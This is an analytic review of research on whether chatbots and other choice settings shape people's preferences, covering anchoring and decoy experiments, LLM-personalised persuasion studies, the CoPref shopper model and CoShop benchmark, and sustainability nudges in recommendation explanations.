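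Later studies found weaker effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, 2012) found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List, 2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. It seems safest to conclude that an arbitrary number can sometimes influence a valuation, but that the threefold difference for the keyboard is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

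The keyboard experiment also changed only how much people would pay for things they already wanted. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) came closer to preference formation. Its studies suggest that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it. In one study, students heard a professor recite poetry. Those who were then asked whether they would pay to attend a reading offered money to attend, while those asked whether they would attend for a payment demanded money. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings.

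Here the opening question affected the direction of the preference, which the tent and sofa results can't show. The question may still have worked by giving information, since a professor who proposes to charge for a reading implies that somebody would pay to hear it, and one who offers to pay listeners implies the opposite.

### What makes a new preference last

Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments with noise suggest that constructed preferences may become stable fastest when people practise on difficult trade-offs, but the evidence is thin. The researchers had each student make 45 choices between pairs of noises and then rate all the noises. They counted a violation whenever a student had chosen the noise that he or she later rated lower. The planned comparisons between groups found no significant differences in total violations. However, violations declined over time in every group except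 the one that had practised on hard choices, as one would expect if that group had already done most of its learning.

Students' confidence in their preferences was a poor guide to how stable those preferences were. Students who practised on easy pairs, where one noise was plainly better, expressed stronger preferences than those who practised on hard ones. Hoeffler and Ariely suggest that the easy pairs gave them a false sense of knowing what they liked. A chatbot that makes a choice feel simple might have the same effect, so a buyer's confidence that she now knows what she wants is weak evidence that she does.

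In a further study, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens that differed in price, capacity and power. As they went on, they chose faster and became more certain how much each attribute mattered to them. Their choices conflicted with the ratings they gave at the end 60% of the time in the first six rounds and 49% in the last six. Random choices would have conflicted about two-thirds of the time, so the early choices were barely better than chance. Practice may have stabilised the students' preferences, but the later choices were also made closer in time to the ratings, so tastes that kept drifting at a steady pace would have produced the same improvement.

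Preferences that start from a trick can persist too. In asymmetric dominance, an experimenter adds an option that is clearly worse than one existing option but not clearly worse than the other. Suppose laptop A has more memory and laptop B has a faster processor. Adding a decoy with the same memory as A but a slower processor makes A look better, although A and B haven't changed. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* (Shen and Liu, 2016) found that such a decoy raised A's share from 30% to 63% in one set of laptops.

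Shen and Liu wanted to know what people learn from choosing among options that include a decoy. In their first experiment, students chose among products such as toothpaste and maple syrup, and only some of them saw decoys. After five minutes on an unrelated task, the students chose again from sets with a new middle option and no decoy. Those who had seen decoys earlier picked the middle option 31% of the time, compared with 47% for those who hadn't. Shen and Liu reason that people pick the middle option when they are unsure how much each attribute matters to them, and that the decoys had helped students settle this.

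The second experiment, in which 181 students chose between laptops over six rounds, supports them less well. The middle option's share was almost the same in both groups, at 44% and 45%. A difference appeared only when Shen and Liu compared students who had chosen A equally often. That comparison is unfair, because someone who repeatedly picks A without a decoy has shown a stronger liking for what A offers than someone who picks it as often with one.

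Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, identify a related problem in a standard experiment from the 1950s. Participants rate some objects, choose between two of them, and rate them again. The chosen object's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls, which psychologists had taken as evidence that choosing changes attitudes. But they point out that the ratings can spread apart even if attitudes stay the same, because the first rating is only a rough measure and the choice gives further information about what the person liked from the start.

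Comparing everyone in Shen and Liu's randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. In the final set, which had no decoy, 18% of the students who had earlier seen decoys chose the laptop with the most memory, compared with 6% of the others. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the decoys did affect choices even after they were removed. It is less clear whether the students had learned to value memory. The same laptop had appeared in the previous set, where far more of the decoy group had chosen it, and some of them may have repeated their earlier choice.

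Preferences measured after a five-minute delay are also weak evidence of what people will prefer a month later. Shen and Liu cite earlier studies, including one in which constructed preferences could last for years and another in which they faded within minutes.

### When learning looks like priming

Political researchers long thought campaigns and news coverage could prime an issue, leading voters to give it more weight when judging candidates. The usual evidence was that people's opinions on the issue became better predictors of their votes. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz showed in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (2009) that this evidence has another explanation.

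One case was the 2000 US presidential campaign, in which George W. Bush proposed investing Social Security money in the stock market. In a hypothetical example, 100 Bush supporters and 100 supporters of his opponent, Al Gore, are each split evenly on the proposal before the campaign, so a person's opinion of it doesn't predict their vote. After the campaign, 70 of the Bush voters favour the proposal, but only 30 of the Gore voters do. Opinion now predicts votes quite well, and the issue appears to matter more to voters than it did before.

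The figures have at least two possible explanations. Voters may have changed candidate to match their opinion of the proposal, with 20 Gore supporters who liked it moving to Bush and 20 Bush supporters who disliked it moving to Gore. Or they may have kept their candidate and changed their opinion, with 20 Bush supporters coming to favour the proposal after learning that Bush did, and 20 Gore supporters turning against it after learning that Gore opposed it.

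A survey taken only after the campaign can't show whether people voted on an opinion they already held or took that opinion from the side they already preferred. Lenz used panel surveys, which interview the same people more than once, to see whether people's earlier opinions came to matter more to their votes. Across four cases of supposed priming, he found little evidence that they did. Many people had instead learned where the parties or candidates stood and then adopted their preferred side's position.

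Researchers studying chatbots could make the same mistake. Suppose voters discuss housing with an AI, and afterwards their views on housing predict their votes more accurately. The conversation may have made housing matter more to them, or they may have learned their party's position from it and adopted that position. To find out, researchers should record people's views on housing, their preferred party and their knowledge of the parties' positions before the conversation. They can then check whether the earlier views come to influence votes more, and whether opinions change mainly among people who have just learned their party's position.

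A similar problem can arise in shopping. A buyer who trusts a chatbot may accept the boot it recommends, notice that the boot is wide, and conclude that width must be important. Her choice would then have caused her stated weight on width, but a researcher who measured that weight only afterwards might think it had caused the choice.

Even careful measurement of choices can miss what people care about, because people also neglect attributes that matter to them. *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* (Conlon, 2025) reports an experiment in which the experimenter set how much each attribute was worth to participants. Participants still reacted much more to some attributes than to others. Telling them the value of a desirable attribute greatly increased their attention to it, even when they already knew the value and could see that the message was redundant.

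If a chatbot merely repeats how wide a boot is, buyers may start to act as though they valued width more. Giving every group in an experiment the same fact sheet controls for what people know, but the sheet itself may draw everyone's attention to width and hide part of the conversation's effect. Adding a group that receives neither the sheet nor the conversation would show how large the sheet's effect is.

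## Does AI persuade better when it matches a person's existing profile?

Profile matching means fitting a message to the traits, values or preferences a person already has. It can persuade people without giving them anything new to care about. Language models can do it cheaply for millions of people, and matched messages have sometimes been more persuasive than unmatched ones. But a study of 77,000 people found that matching added little, and recent experiments suggest that its effect depends on which facts about a person the AI uses.

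### From a trait to a message

Suppose a shop's chatbot tries to sell boots to the hiker by matching her profile. She mentions that she has booked every night of her route in advance, so the chatbot classes her as conscientious. Conscientiousness is one of the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. The others are openness to experience, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The chatbot then chooses an argument that should appeal to a conscientious person, such as the boots' long guarantee, and writes the message.

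Before generative AI, advertisers could automatically predict people's traits, for instance from their Facebook likes, but someone still had to write each version of the advert. The review *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* calls this the "identification-customization" challenge and describes how generative AI addresses it.

Whether matching seems to help depends on what the matched message is compared with. Suppose 30% of people buy a pair of boots after a matched message, 30% after a good generic one, and 20% after one written for the opposite personality. The matched message beats the mismatched one by ten percentage points but does no better than the generic one, so the gap shows only that a mismatched message lowers sales.

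### The early experiments

In 2024 Sandra Matz, a computational social scientist at Columbia Business School, and her colleagues published seven experiments, with 1,788 people in total, on whether personalised messages from GPT models are more persuasive. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Six of the seven experiments had no generic message. In several, people compared an advert written for one end of a trait, such as extraversion, with an advert written for the other end. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) nevertheless summarises the experiments as showing that personalised messages consistently beat generic ones.

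Only the last experiment compared personalised adverts with generic ones. People who saw a personalised advert for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more on the trip than people who saw a generic one. For a pair of trainers, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

Salvi and colleagues had GPT-4 debate political topics with people. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent, and significantly more persuasive than one when it had a little personal information about the other debater. This suggests that personalisation helps, but both versions of GPT-4 were compared with humans, so the difference between the two versions could still be small and uncertain. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) adds that personalisation in these debates worked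 when people's opinions were weak or moderate, but not when they were strong.

Pooled studies don't yet settle whether personalisation makes AI more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared LLMs with human persuaders. It found almost no difference overall, but only one of the estimates, from Salvi's debates, involved personalisation.

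Hackenburg and Margetts used GPT-4 to write political messages, some of them targeted to the reader's demographic and political profile. The messages were generally persuasive, but Noels and colleagues report that the targeted ones were not necessarily more effective than good generic ones.

Research by Lin and colleagues shows that a study can mislead if it has no generic message for comparison. In three experiments on political persuasion, the chatbot personalised its answers for everyone. In a later analysis, personalisation came out as the most effective strategy. The researchers then ran a fourth experiment in which some people received answers that were not personalised and, as Yazan and colleagues recount, found no significant difference. Perhaps the conversations that looked most personalised went better for other reasons, such as a more talkative participant.

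### Which facts about a person matter

Many of these political studies matched messages to people's demographics or party. Someone's age may have nothing to do with why she holds an opinion, so an argument tailored to her age may not interest her. Two experiments from 2026 used other information and had opposite results.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers chose them so that any order would be defensible. After discussing the companies with a chatbot that argued for a particular ranking, participants ranked them again.

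The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation separately. For half the participants, the chatbot adapted its tone to their personality. For half, it tailored its arguments to facts such as their job, age and income, and to their answers to a questionnaire about values. For example, it might say that a company suited someone who would rather own something lasting than make a quick profit. The evidence about the companies was the same in every version.

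When the chatbot used details of people's lives in its arguments, 59.2% of them changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Their odds of moving further towards the chatbot's ranking were also about twice as high. Matching the chatbot's tone to people's personalities had no reliable effect. Neither kind of personalisation led people to rate the chatbot as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct, so users' ratings of a chatbot may be a poor sign of its influence on them.

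Participants also rated how likely they would be to invest in each company, from 0 to 100. On average, the gap between the chatbot's top and bottom choices moved about 27 points in the chatbot's favour, whether or not it had tied its arguments to participants' lives. So personalisation affected the rankings but had no detectable effect on the ratings. People's preferences between Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets also depended on how they were asked. Here, personalisation may mainly have changed the order of companies that people rated almost equally, since a tiny change in rating is enough to reverse a ranking.

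Yazan and colleagues used a fictional decision so that nobody would have an opinion in advance. The city of Harborview was planning a flood barrier, and experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. After reading the experts' view, 407 people in the United Kingdom talked to a chatbot that argued against it. For some, the chatbot mentioned their work, studies or hobbies in its explanations and drew analogies from them. Some talked to a warm version that praised their questions and used emojis. All versions of the chatbot used the same underlying arguments.

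The plain version, with neither addition, lowered confidence in the experts most. Adding either personal analogies or warmth alone weakened that effect by about seven points on a 100-point scale, but the version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Which version people talked to made no detectable difference to their decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, so the chatbot was influential even without matching.

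The two experiments differ in many ways, but the relevance of the personal details may explain much of the contrast. A fact about a person may help persuasion when it is relevant to the decision, but not when mentioning it merely shows that the AI knows it. An investor's age and appetite for risk affect which shares suit her, so mentioning them can give her a reason to prefer one. A keen cook learns nothing about whether the budget is too high from hearing a flood barrier compared to a saucepan lid. The personalised answers in the Harborview study were also about 21 words longer, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that the additions may have diluted the arguments.

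### When everyone prefers the same message

A message that fits its reader's personality may persuade them for a reason other than the fit. Xu and colleagues ran three studies with 618 people in China, nearly all of them graduates. GPT-4 wrote pairs of messages on the same subject, one for people high in a personality trait and one for people low in it. Participants rated which message was more persuasive on a scale from 1 to 11, where 6 meant equally persuasive, and then took a personality test.

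The first study tested messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination, matched to people's openness or conscientiousness. Matching had a reliable effect in only one of the four combinations, vaccination and conscientiousness. The smartwatch messages suggest why. For people low in openness, GPT-4 wrote about quick access to health data, calls and payments. For people high in openness, it called the watch "a timepiece of art" and hardly mentioned what it did. GPT-4 was told to write for someone artistic, and it wrote artistic prose instead of giving reasons an artistic person might want a smartwatch.

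In the second study, the researchers told GPT-4 which features every message had to cover, so that the two versions differed mainly in style. Matching now had small to moderate effects in nearly every combination, with differences of 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations between people high and low in the trait. In the third study, they extended this to five other topics and found reliable effects in 16 of 18 tests.

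But people also shared preferences that were unrelated to their own personality. People have stereotypes about how most topics are discussed, and they expect excitement about music festivals and warmth about disaster relief. Across the whole sample, people preferred the extraverted message about a music festival by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations, and the agreeable message about disaster relief by 0.49 to 0.52. They had little preference between the messages about bottled water, which has no obvious stereotype.

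A matching effect doesn't mean that each person prefers the message written for them. Suppose extraverts give the extraverted festival message an average of 8.5 on the 11-point scale and introverts give it 7.5. Matching has an effect here, because extraverts like the message more than introverts do. But 7.5 is above the midpoint, so introverts also prefer the extraverted message, and an advertiser who sent them the introverted version would be sending the one they liked less.

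The reported figures imply that even the less extraverted half of the sample preferred, on average, the extraverted message for the festival. The largest matching effect in the third study was a difference of 0.68 standard deviations between the upper and lower halves of the sample, so each half was at most about 0.34 from the overall average. For the festival, that average was at least 0.65 above the midpoint.

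If an extraverted festival advert beats a generic one among extraverts, that may therefore be because it suits festivals rather than extraverts. To find out, researchers need to show the same advert to introverts. They should also measure what people do, which Xu and colleagues did not, since people who find a message persuasive don't necessarily buy the watch or get the vaccine.

### How well does a profile predict a choice?

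Matching also assumes that the profile is right. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a persuader knows exactly what someone values. The study was about theory of mind, the ability to understand behaviour in terms of what other people believe and want.

In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three attributes, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute, which gives it a weight of 1, −1 or 0 in the multi-attribute sum. The target then picks the proposal with the highest total.

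The persuader knows all nine facts about the proposals, while the target lacks four of them. In one game, the target initially prefers proposal C, and the persuader wants it to choose A. The target will choose A if it learns that A speeds up development, which it likes, and that C reduces safety. But if it also learns that B increases both speed and trust, it chooses B. The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and withhold others, depending on what the target values and already knows. Revealing facts at random works at most about 7.5% of the time.

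In half the games, the persuader could see what the target valued and knew, and in the other half it had to ask or guess. The AI persuader was o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

| Target | Could the persuader see the target's profile? | Success of o3 | Success of human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot with fixed values | No | 6% | 29% |
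| Bot with fixed values | Yes | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing assigned values | No | 51% | 34% |
| Person playing assigned values | Yes | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | No | 43% | 37% |
| Person with their own values | Yes | 94% | 54% |

Knowing the bot's profile helped o3 a great deal. It rarely discovered what the bot valued on its own, but it could use that information when given it. With people, o3 often succeeded without the profile. It asked few questions and supplied many facts, and people were more forthcoming than the bot.

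The bottom row supports matching only tentatively. When o3 could see people's own survey answers, it succeeded 94% of the time, but that figure comes from only 18 games. The benefit of seeing the profile was no longer significant when the researchers put back the games they had excluded.

In the third experiment, targets first answered a survey about whether they wanted each attribute to increase or decrease. The researchers used the answers to predict which proposal each person would choose before the conversation began. They dropped 52 of the 422 games because they were unfinished, and another 224 because the person chose a different proposal. The prediction therefore failed in 61% of the 370 finished games, compared with the 67% expected if people had picked one of the three proposals at random.

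Much of the mismatch in the third experiment probably came from people misreading the game or not working through it, so it is weak evidence that they had no stable values for a survey to find. In the second experiment, the researchers assigned people values, displayed those values and paid a bonus for choosing accordingly, but the first choice was still wrong in 182 of 366 finished games (50%).

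The profile was also crude. The survey had five possible answers, but the researchers reduced them to like, dislike and indifferent. The profile therefore gave safety and speed equal weight for someone who cared a great deal about safety and only slightly about speed. That person's choice could match their values perfectly and still contradict the prediction.

Some people may still have worked out what they wanted only when they saw the proposals. To find out how many, researchers could give the same people the survey and the choices twice, some days apart. If the survey answers and the choices were both stable but didn't match, the profile would be missing something. If the choices themselves kept changing, there would be less for a profile to capture. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against stable preferences, but fairly strong evidence that a few survey answers are a poor basis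 for matching. Chen and colleagues similarly found that people's stated priorities revealed little about which chatbot responses they liked.

The exclusions also limit what we can learn from the success rates about new preferences. Moore and colleagues kept only people whose first choice agreed with their survey answers, so people who were still making up their minds were more likely to be excluded. They might have been the easiest to lead towards a new preference.

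Moore and colleagues argue that the persuaders probably changed how much weight people gave the attributes. Their evidence is that people with their own values often changed their minds when a bot with the same surveyed values would not have. With o3 as the persuader, the success rate was 66% with people and 12% with the bot given the same information. But this gap of 54 percentage points was only slightly larger than the 49-point gap in the second experiment, where people had assigned values and no reason to change them. Some of the gap comes from ties, since the bot kept its first choice whenever two proposals were equally good, while people could switch. Persuaders may have changed some people's weights, but we would need to measure the weights again afterwards to know.

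### When matching works too well

An accurate profile brings a different problem. Matz also studied what happens when an AI agent makes people's choices for them. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared the choices of 1,000 Facebook users with those made by a generic agent and by one personalised to each user. It examined how much people's choices differ from other people's and how varied each person's own choices are.

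A generic agent tends to favour popular options, which makes different people's choices more alike. The study's hypothesis was that a personalised agent could reduce variety within one person's choices even further. Suppose someone watches thrillers 60% of the time, documentaries 30% and musicals 10%. An agent that picks a thriller every evening will match her own choice 60% of the time, while an agent that picks each kind as often as she does will match it only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). The first agent is more accurate, but if she follows its picks, she will stop watching documentaries and musicals.

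Columbia Business School's *AI Is Making You Boring* summarises the finding as more predictable, less varied choices. Matz told CBS News that AI tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences" (*AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*).

Agents made these choices on people's behalf, so the choices don't show that anyone's tastes became narrower. But people often form preferences by trying things, and someone who only gets thrillers has fewer chances to find out whether she would like opera. Her viewing record would also come to contain only thrillers, and the agent's profile of her would look more accurate each month. A researcher who saw only that record might take it as proof of a stable preference, when the agent had removed the opportunities for it to change.

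### What a successful match says about new preferences

When a matched message works, the simplest explanation is that it appealed to a preference the person already had. If a hiker who cares mostly about price buys boots B because they now seem good value, the hiker hasn't come to care about anything new.

But a message designed for profile matching could instead work as attribute priming. GPT-4 described the smartwatch as a work of art to match people who were already open to new experiences. That description might have led a reader who had thought of watches only as useful to consider whether one expressed her personality. Xu and colleagues made this much less likely in their later studies by having every message mention the same features.

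Matching can also create a preference that the profile didn't determine. Rahman and colleagues rotated the chatbot through all six possible rankings of the companies, regardless of what the participant had said. The chatbot had to connect its assigned ranking to the participant's life and values. Of two investors who wanted something lasting, one might have heard why that favoured company A and the other why it favoured company C. If both were persuaded, they would have ended up with opposite preferences that seemed to follow from the same value.

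Such a preference could be new, and the persuader would have chosen its direction. It would still be derived, in Strohmaier and Messerli's sense, from an old wish for a lasting investment and a belief about which company offered one. So matching can help create new preferences among options. But because it appeals to ends the person already has, it is poorly suited to showing that they have acquired a new one.

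When a message matched to a person's profile fails to persuade them, the result is just as hard to interpret. The profile may have been wrong, the message may have been badly written, or the person may have had no settled preference for the message to appeal to.

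## Can a chatbot create a preference about a feature the user had not considered?

A chatbot can bring up a feature the user has never thought of. In one small study, most people who were unsure about a feature of a sweater stated a preference after seeing examples or reading an explanation. It is harder to tell whether such a preference is new or already existed. The most detailed model of the process can't settle this because it gives every user fixed tastes in advance.

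### How CoPref works

Designers of shopping agents usually assume an expert customer who can answer any question about what she wants. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that this is unrealistic. Someone buying her first hiking boots may not know that boots come in different widths, or that the depth of the lugs (the studs on the sole) affects what ground she can safely walk on. Asking her how deep she wants the lugs won't help. Their paper, *Beyond expert users*, proposes a model of such users called CoPref (short for "co-constructed preferences").

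The model starts with a set of features, *F*, such as price, colour and lug depth. The user's preference state at turn *t*, written *S*ₜ, contains the features on which she has a preference so far. A turn is one message from the user and one reply from the agent. An expert's state equals *F* throughout, but a CoPref user starts with a small state that grows with each turn:

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *S*ₜ ∪ {features that the agent's reply at turn *t* unlocks}

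What a user needs to form a preference about a feature depends on the type of feature. Since the 1970s, economists have sorted product features by what a buyer needs to judge them, and CoPref applies the same types to forming preferences.

| Type of feature | Example | What unlocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Price | A question, an example or an explanation |
| Experience | A slogan printed on a shirt | Examples of real products |
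| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | An explanation |

Suppose the hiker starts with preferences about only price and colour. For her, size is a search feature, ankle height an experience feature and lug depth a credence feature. The agent asks about size and lug depth, and she can answer only the question about size. It then shows her a high boot and a low one, and she forms a preference about ankle height. When it explains that deep lugs grip mud better, she forms one about lug depth too. She then judges the boots it recommends on all five features. Without the explanation, she might have been unable to tell the right pair from a similar one.

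A feature's type can differ from person to person. A mountain guide, for example, needs no explanation of lugs. Häubl and Murray's tent program could only ask questions, which under CoPref would have no effect on a shopper who doesn't understand the feature.

CoPref also simplifies how preferences form, since one suitable message is always enough to unlock a feature and users never forget or revise a preference. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real people may need several attempts and may change their minds.

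### What 25 sweater shoppers did

To check the model's assumptions, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. The participants filled in a form instead of holding a conversation. The form covered ten features, including neckline, material and whether the sweater had a belt or tie. For each feature, people could type a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Those who asked for help answered again after receiving it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the explanations.

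Everyone asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations at some point. People then typed a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of those where they had asked for an explanation. Requests for explanations were rare and mostly concerned a few features, such as shoulder style.

These percentages count pairs of a person and a feature, so a few indecisive people may have supplied many of the cases. The researchers recruited participants by word of mouth, and most were probably under 30. People chose which kind of help to request and for which features, so the gap between 85% and 75% doesn't show that examples work better than explanations. The study also had no comparison group that answered a second time without help, and some people might have typed something anyway.

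A typed answer is also weak evidence of a preference. Someone who has just asked to see necklines may feel she ought to pick one, and she gives up nothing by typing "V-neck". She could give the same answer whether she would pay £5 more for a V-neck or was just naming the last picture she saw.

In other respects, the study may undercount successes. When someone said at once that they didn't care about a feature, the researchers treated that as a settled view, but they didn't count the same answer as a success when it came after an explanation. Yet a person who learns what a dropped shoulder is and decides that it doesn't matter has also formed a view.

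The form also brought up every feature itself. A shopper who had never thought about belts on sweaters might have typed "no belt" immediately, and the researchers would have counted that as a preference she could state without help. But she may have worked it out on the spot, as people seem to have done when they priced Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets. The study is good evidence that shoppers are often unsure what they want and that help lets them answer, but it can't show which answers were new preferences.

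### A test with simulated shoppers

Saracay and colleagues also built CoShop, a benchmark that tests how well AI agents serve CoPref users. It uses catalogues of clothes, films and books, with 100 simulated users for each. Each user is based on a real customer and has a hidden target, which is the last item that customer bought or, for films and books, rated highly.

The agent talks with the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue on its own, and writes a report recommending five items. The user then picks one, using only the preferences in her state by then. Both succeed if she picks the target, so the agent can find the target and still fail because she doesn't recognise it.

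Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received the user's full preferences at the start, but 27.6% with CoPref users. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when questions could unlock every feature and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any catalogue, and the best score for books was 20%.

The agents searched well but taught users poorly. None of them volunteered explanations of technical features, so no credence feature entered a user's state. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to ask users to confirm things they had already said clearly. When the researchers replaced the agents' descriptions of items with complete ones from the catalogue, the score of GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, rose from 36% to 46%. Better instructions might therefore help a lot, and newer models may already do better.

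The scores are weaker evidence about people because an LLM, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the users' messages and made their final choices. It also read the agents' messages to work out which features they had unlocked, and it interpreted 74% of questions and 94% of items correctly. Some preferences presumably failed to form because the model misread a question.

The benchmark also assigns types to features in an odd way. If 10% of the clothes in the catalogue are green but 40% of a customer's purchases are, colour counts as a search feature for her. If she buys green clothes at about the catalogue's rate, it counts as an experience feature, and if she buys them less often, as a credence feature. This measures her buying habits rather than what she understands. As a result, all 100 simulated readers need a technical explanation before they can have a preference about a book's author.

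Simulated users can differ from real ones in more general ways. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 LLM simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start than people did and objected less when a conversation went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which LLM played the user. CoShop controls its simulator more tightly by basing its replies only on the current preference state. But this makes the simulator follow CoPref's rules, and it is uncertain whether real people follow them.

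### The user's tastes are fixed before the conversation

CoPref has a more basic problem as a model of how preferences form. Each user has a target item, *x*\*, from the start, and her preferred value on any feature *f* is whatever value the target has:

preferred value of *f* = φ*f*(*x*\*)

If the user's target is a wide boot, she will prefer wide boots as soon as she becomes aware of width, whether the agent praised wide boots or narrow ones. The conversation determines which preferences she becomes aware of, but it can't affect what they are.

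Saracay and colleagues cite research holding that preferences are "not pre-formed and waiting to be retrieved", but their own users' preferences can fairly be described as pre-formed. A CoPref user is more like a hiker who has forgotten that narrow boots once gave her blisters than one who has never had a view on width. Despite its name, the model is closer to Plott's idea that people discover their preferences than to Slovic's idea that they construct them.

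CoPref users could never pass the deciding experiment, because each can only end up preferring the width of her target boot. The success rates for wide and narrow boots therefore can't add up to more than 100%, so even a perfect score on CoShop wouldn't be evidence that an agent had created a preference.

The hidden target also gives users too many preferences. Someone who buys a plain navy jumper may never have cared whether it had a detachable hood, but all 100 of CoShop's clothing shoppers have a preference about this. And the model has no attribute weights. It records which width a user prefers but not how much she would pay for it, so it can't represent someone who starts to care more about width and less about price.

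The hidden target gives the benchmark the right answer it needs. If users could acquire any preference an agent suggested, an agent could get full marks by recommending any boot and talking the user into wanting it. Because the target is fixed in advance, an agent can succeed only by helping users find what suits them. This is sensible in a test of helpfulness, but it prevents us from observing whether an agent can create a new preference.

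*DiscoverLLM* (2026) trains models with a similar simulated user, whose hidden intentions become more specific as an AI raises relevant options. It rewards the models for making those intentions more specific. In a study with 75 people, the resulting system improved satisfaction and efficiency compared with other systems. But people might be satisfied whether an AI helped them find out what they wanted or quietly decided for them.

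A user simulator could allow for new preferences by leaving some preferences unset at the start. A simulated user might have a fixed budget but no preference about width, and come to like whichever width the agent explained first. Two agents could then leave the same simulated user with opposite preferences, and researchers could count how often this happened. They would still need experiments with people to know how many preferences to leave unset.

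### Does mentioning sustainability make it matter?

Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, tested what happens when an AI raises a feature people didn't ask for. Their 529 participants chose either an instant coffee or a hotel in Vienna. They first picked the features they wanted, such as a dark roast or a pool, and ranked them by importance. A program then recommended four options that all had the same top-ranked features. Two also had a sustainability feature, such as recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate.

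Each option came with a two-sentence explanation written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions, which differed in how they described the two more sustainable options.

| What the explanation covered | Share who chose a more sustainable option |
|---|---|
| Only the match with the person's stated preferences | 51% |
| The match, plus a plain mention of the sustainability feature | 54% |
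| The match, plus the feature's benefits | 69% |
| The match, plus a statement that similar customers chose it for this feature | 67% |

Simply mentioning sustainability made little difference to people's choices, although they noticed it. On a seven-point scale, those who read the mention agreed far more strongly than the first group that the explanations had used sustainability as a reason. They also rated the explanations as more useful. But with about 130 people per group, the difference of three percentage points in choices is imprecise. A simple calculation from the published shares gives a range from about nine points lower to 15 points higher, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

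In Dietrich and List's model, an attribute that becomes salient carries whatever weight the person already gives it. The options were otherwise closely matched, so even a slight concern for the environment should have tipped many choices. It didn't, perhaps because the label meant little to people. A traveller who reads that a hotel has a "Green Key certification" may not know what the hotel did to earn it.

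The version that stressed benefits told people that the certificate "means it actively reduces environmental harm", while the instructions for the plain version told the model to name the feature "without explaining it". In CoPref's terms, the explanation in the first version could unlock a credence feature. Halimeh and colleagues argue that the underlying facts were the same and only the presentation differed. But someone who didn't know what the certificate meant would have learned something from the explanation, and could have chosen the hotel because this new belief connected it to a concern for the environment they already had.

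The researchers checked that the explanations described the packaging and certificates correctly. But the prompt they published supplied only the person's preferences and the item's attributes, so the AI had no evidence for its statements about what other customers bought. People may have chosen the coffee because they believed these unsupported claims that it was popular.

The study is better evidence that a chatbot can shift a preference than that it can create one. Most adults have heard of recycling, and participants with stronger environmental values were more likely to choose the sustainable options whichever explanation they read. The study also doesn't show how large the shift was. If two coffees score the same on everything else, a person who gives packaging a weight of 0.01 will choose the greener one, and so will a person who gives it a weight of 0.5. The researchers hid prices,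 and the choices were hypothetical, so nobody had to give anything up for greener packaging.

The three versions that mentioned sustainability also put a badge on the sustainable options, because a pilot study had found much weaker effects from text alone. The badge can't explain the differences among those three versions, but a chatbot's words might have less effect without it.

### Arguments for electric cars

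Researchers have tried to choose the attribute of electric cars that will matter most to each driver. In *Understanding and Shifting Preferences for Battery Electric Vehicles*, Aréchiga, Chen and colleagues (2022) first asked 500 American drivers what put them off such cars. The answers fell into 18 groups, including the purchase price and the difficulty of charging. The researchers then asked 4,136 people how much they favoured electric cars, showed each of them one of 35 prewritten messages, and asked again. Support rose by an average of 5.52 points on the study's scale, with average gains for individual messages ranging from 0.3 to 13.1.

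The survey apparently had no control group that was shown no message, so part of the average rise may come from people answering the same question twice or wanting to please the researchers. Those effects can't easily explain why some messages did better than others, but chance can explain some of the difference, since only about 118 people saw each message.

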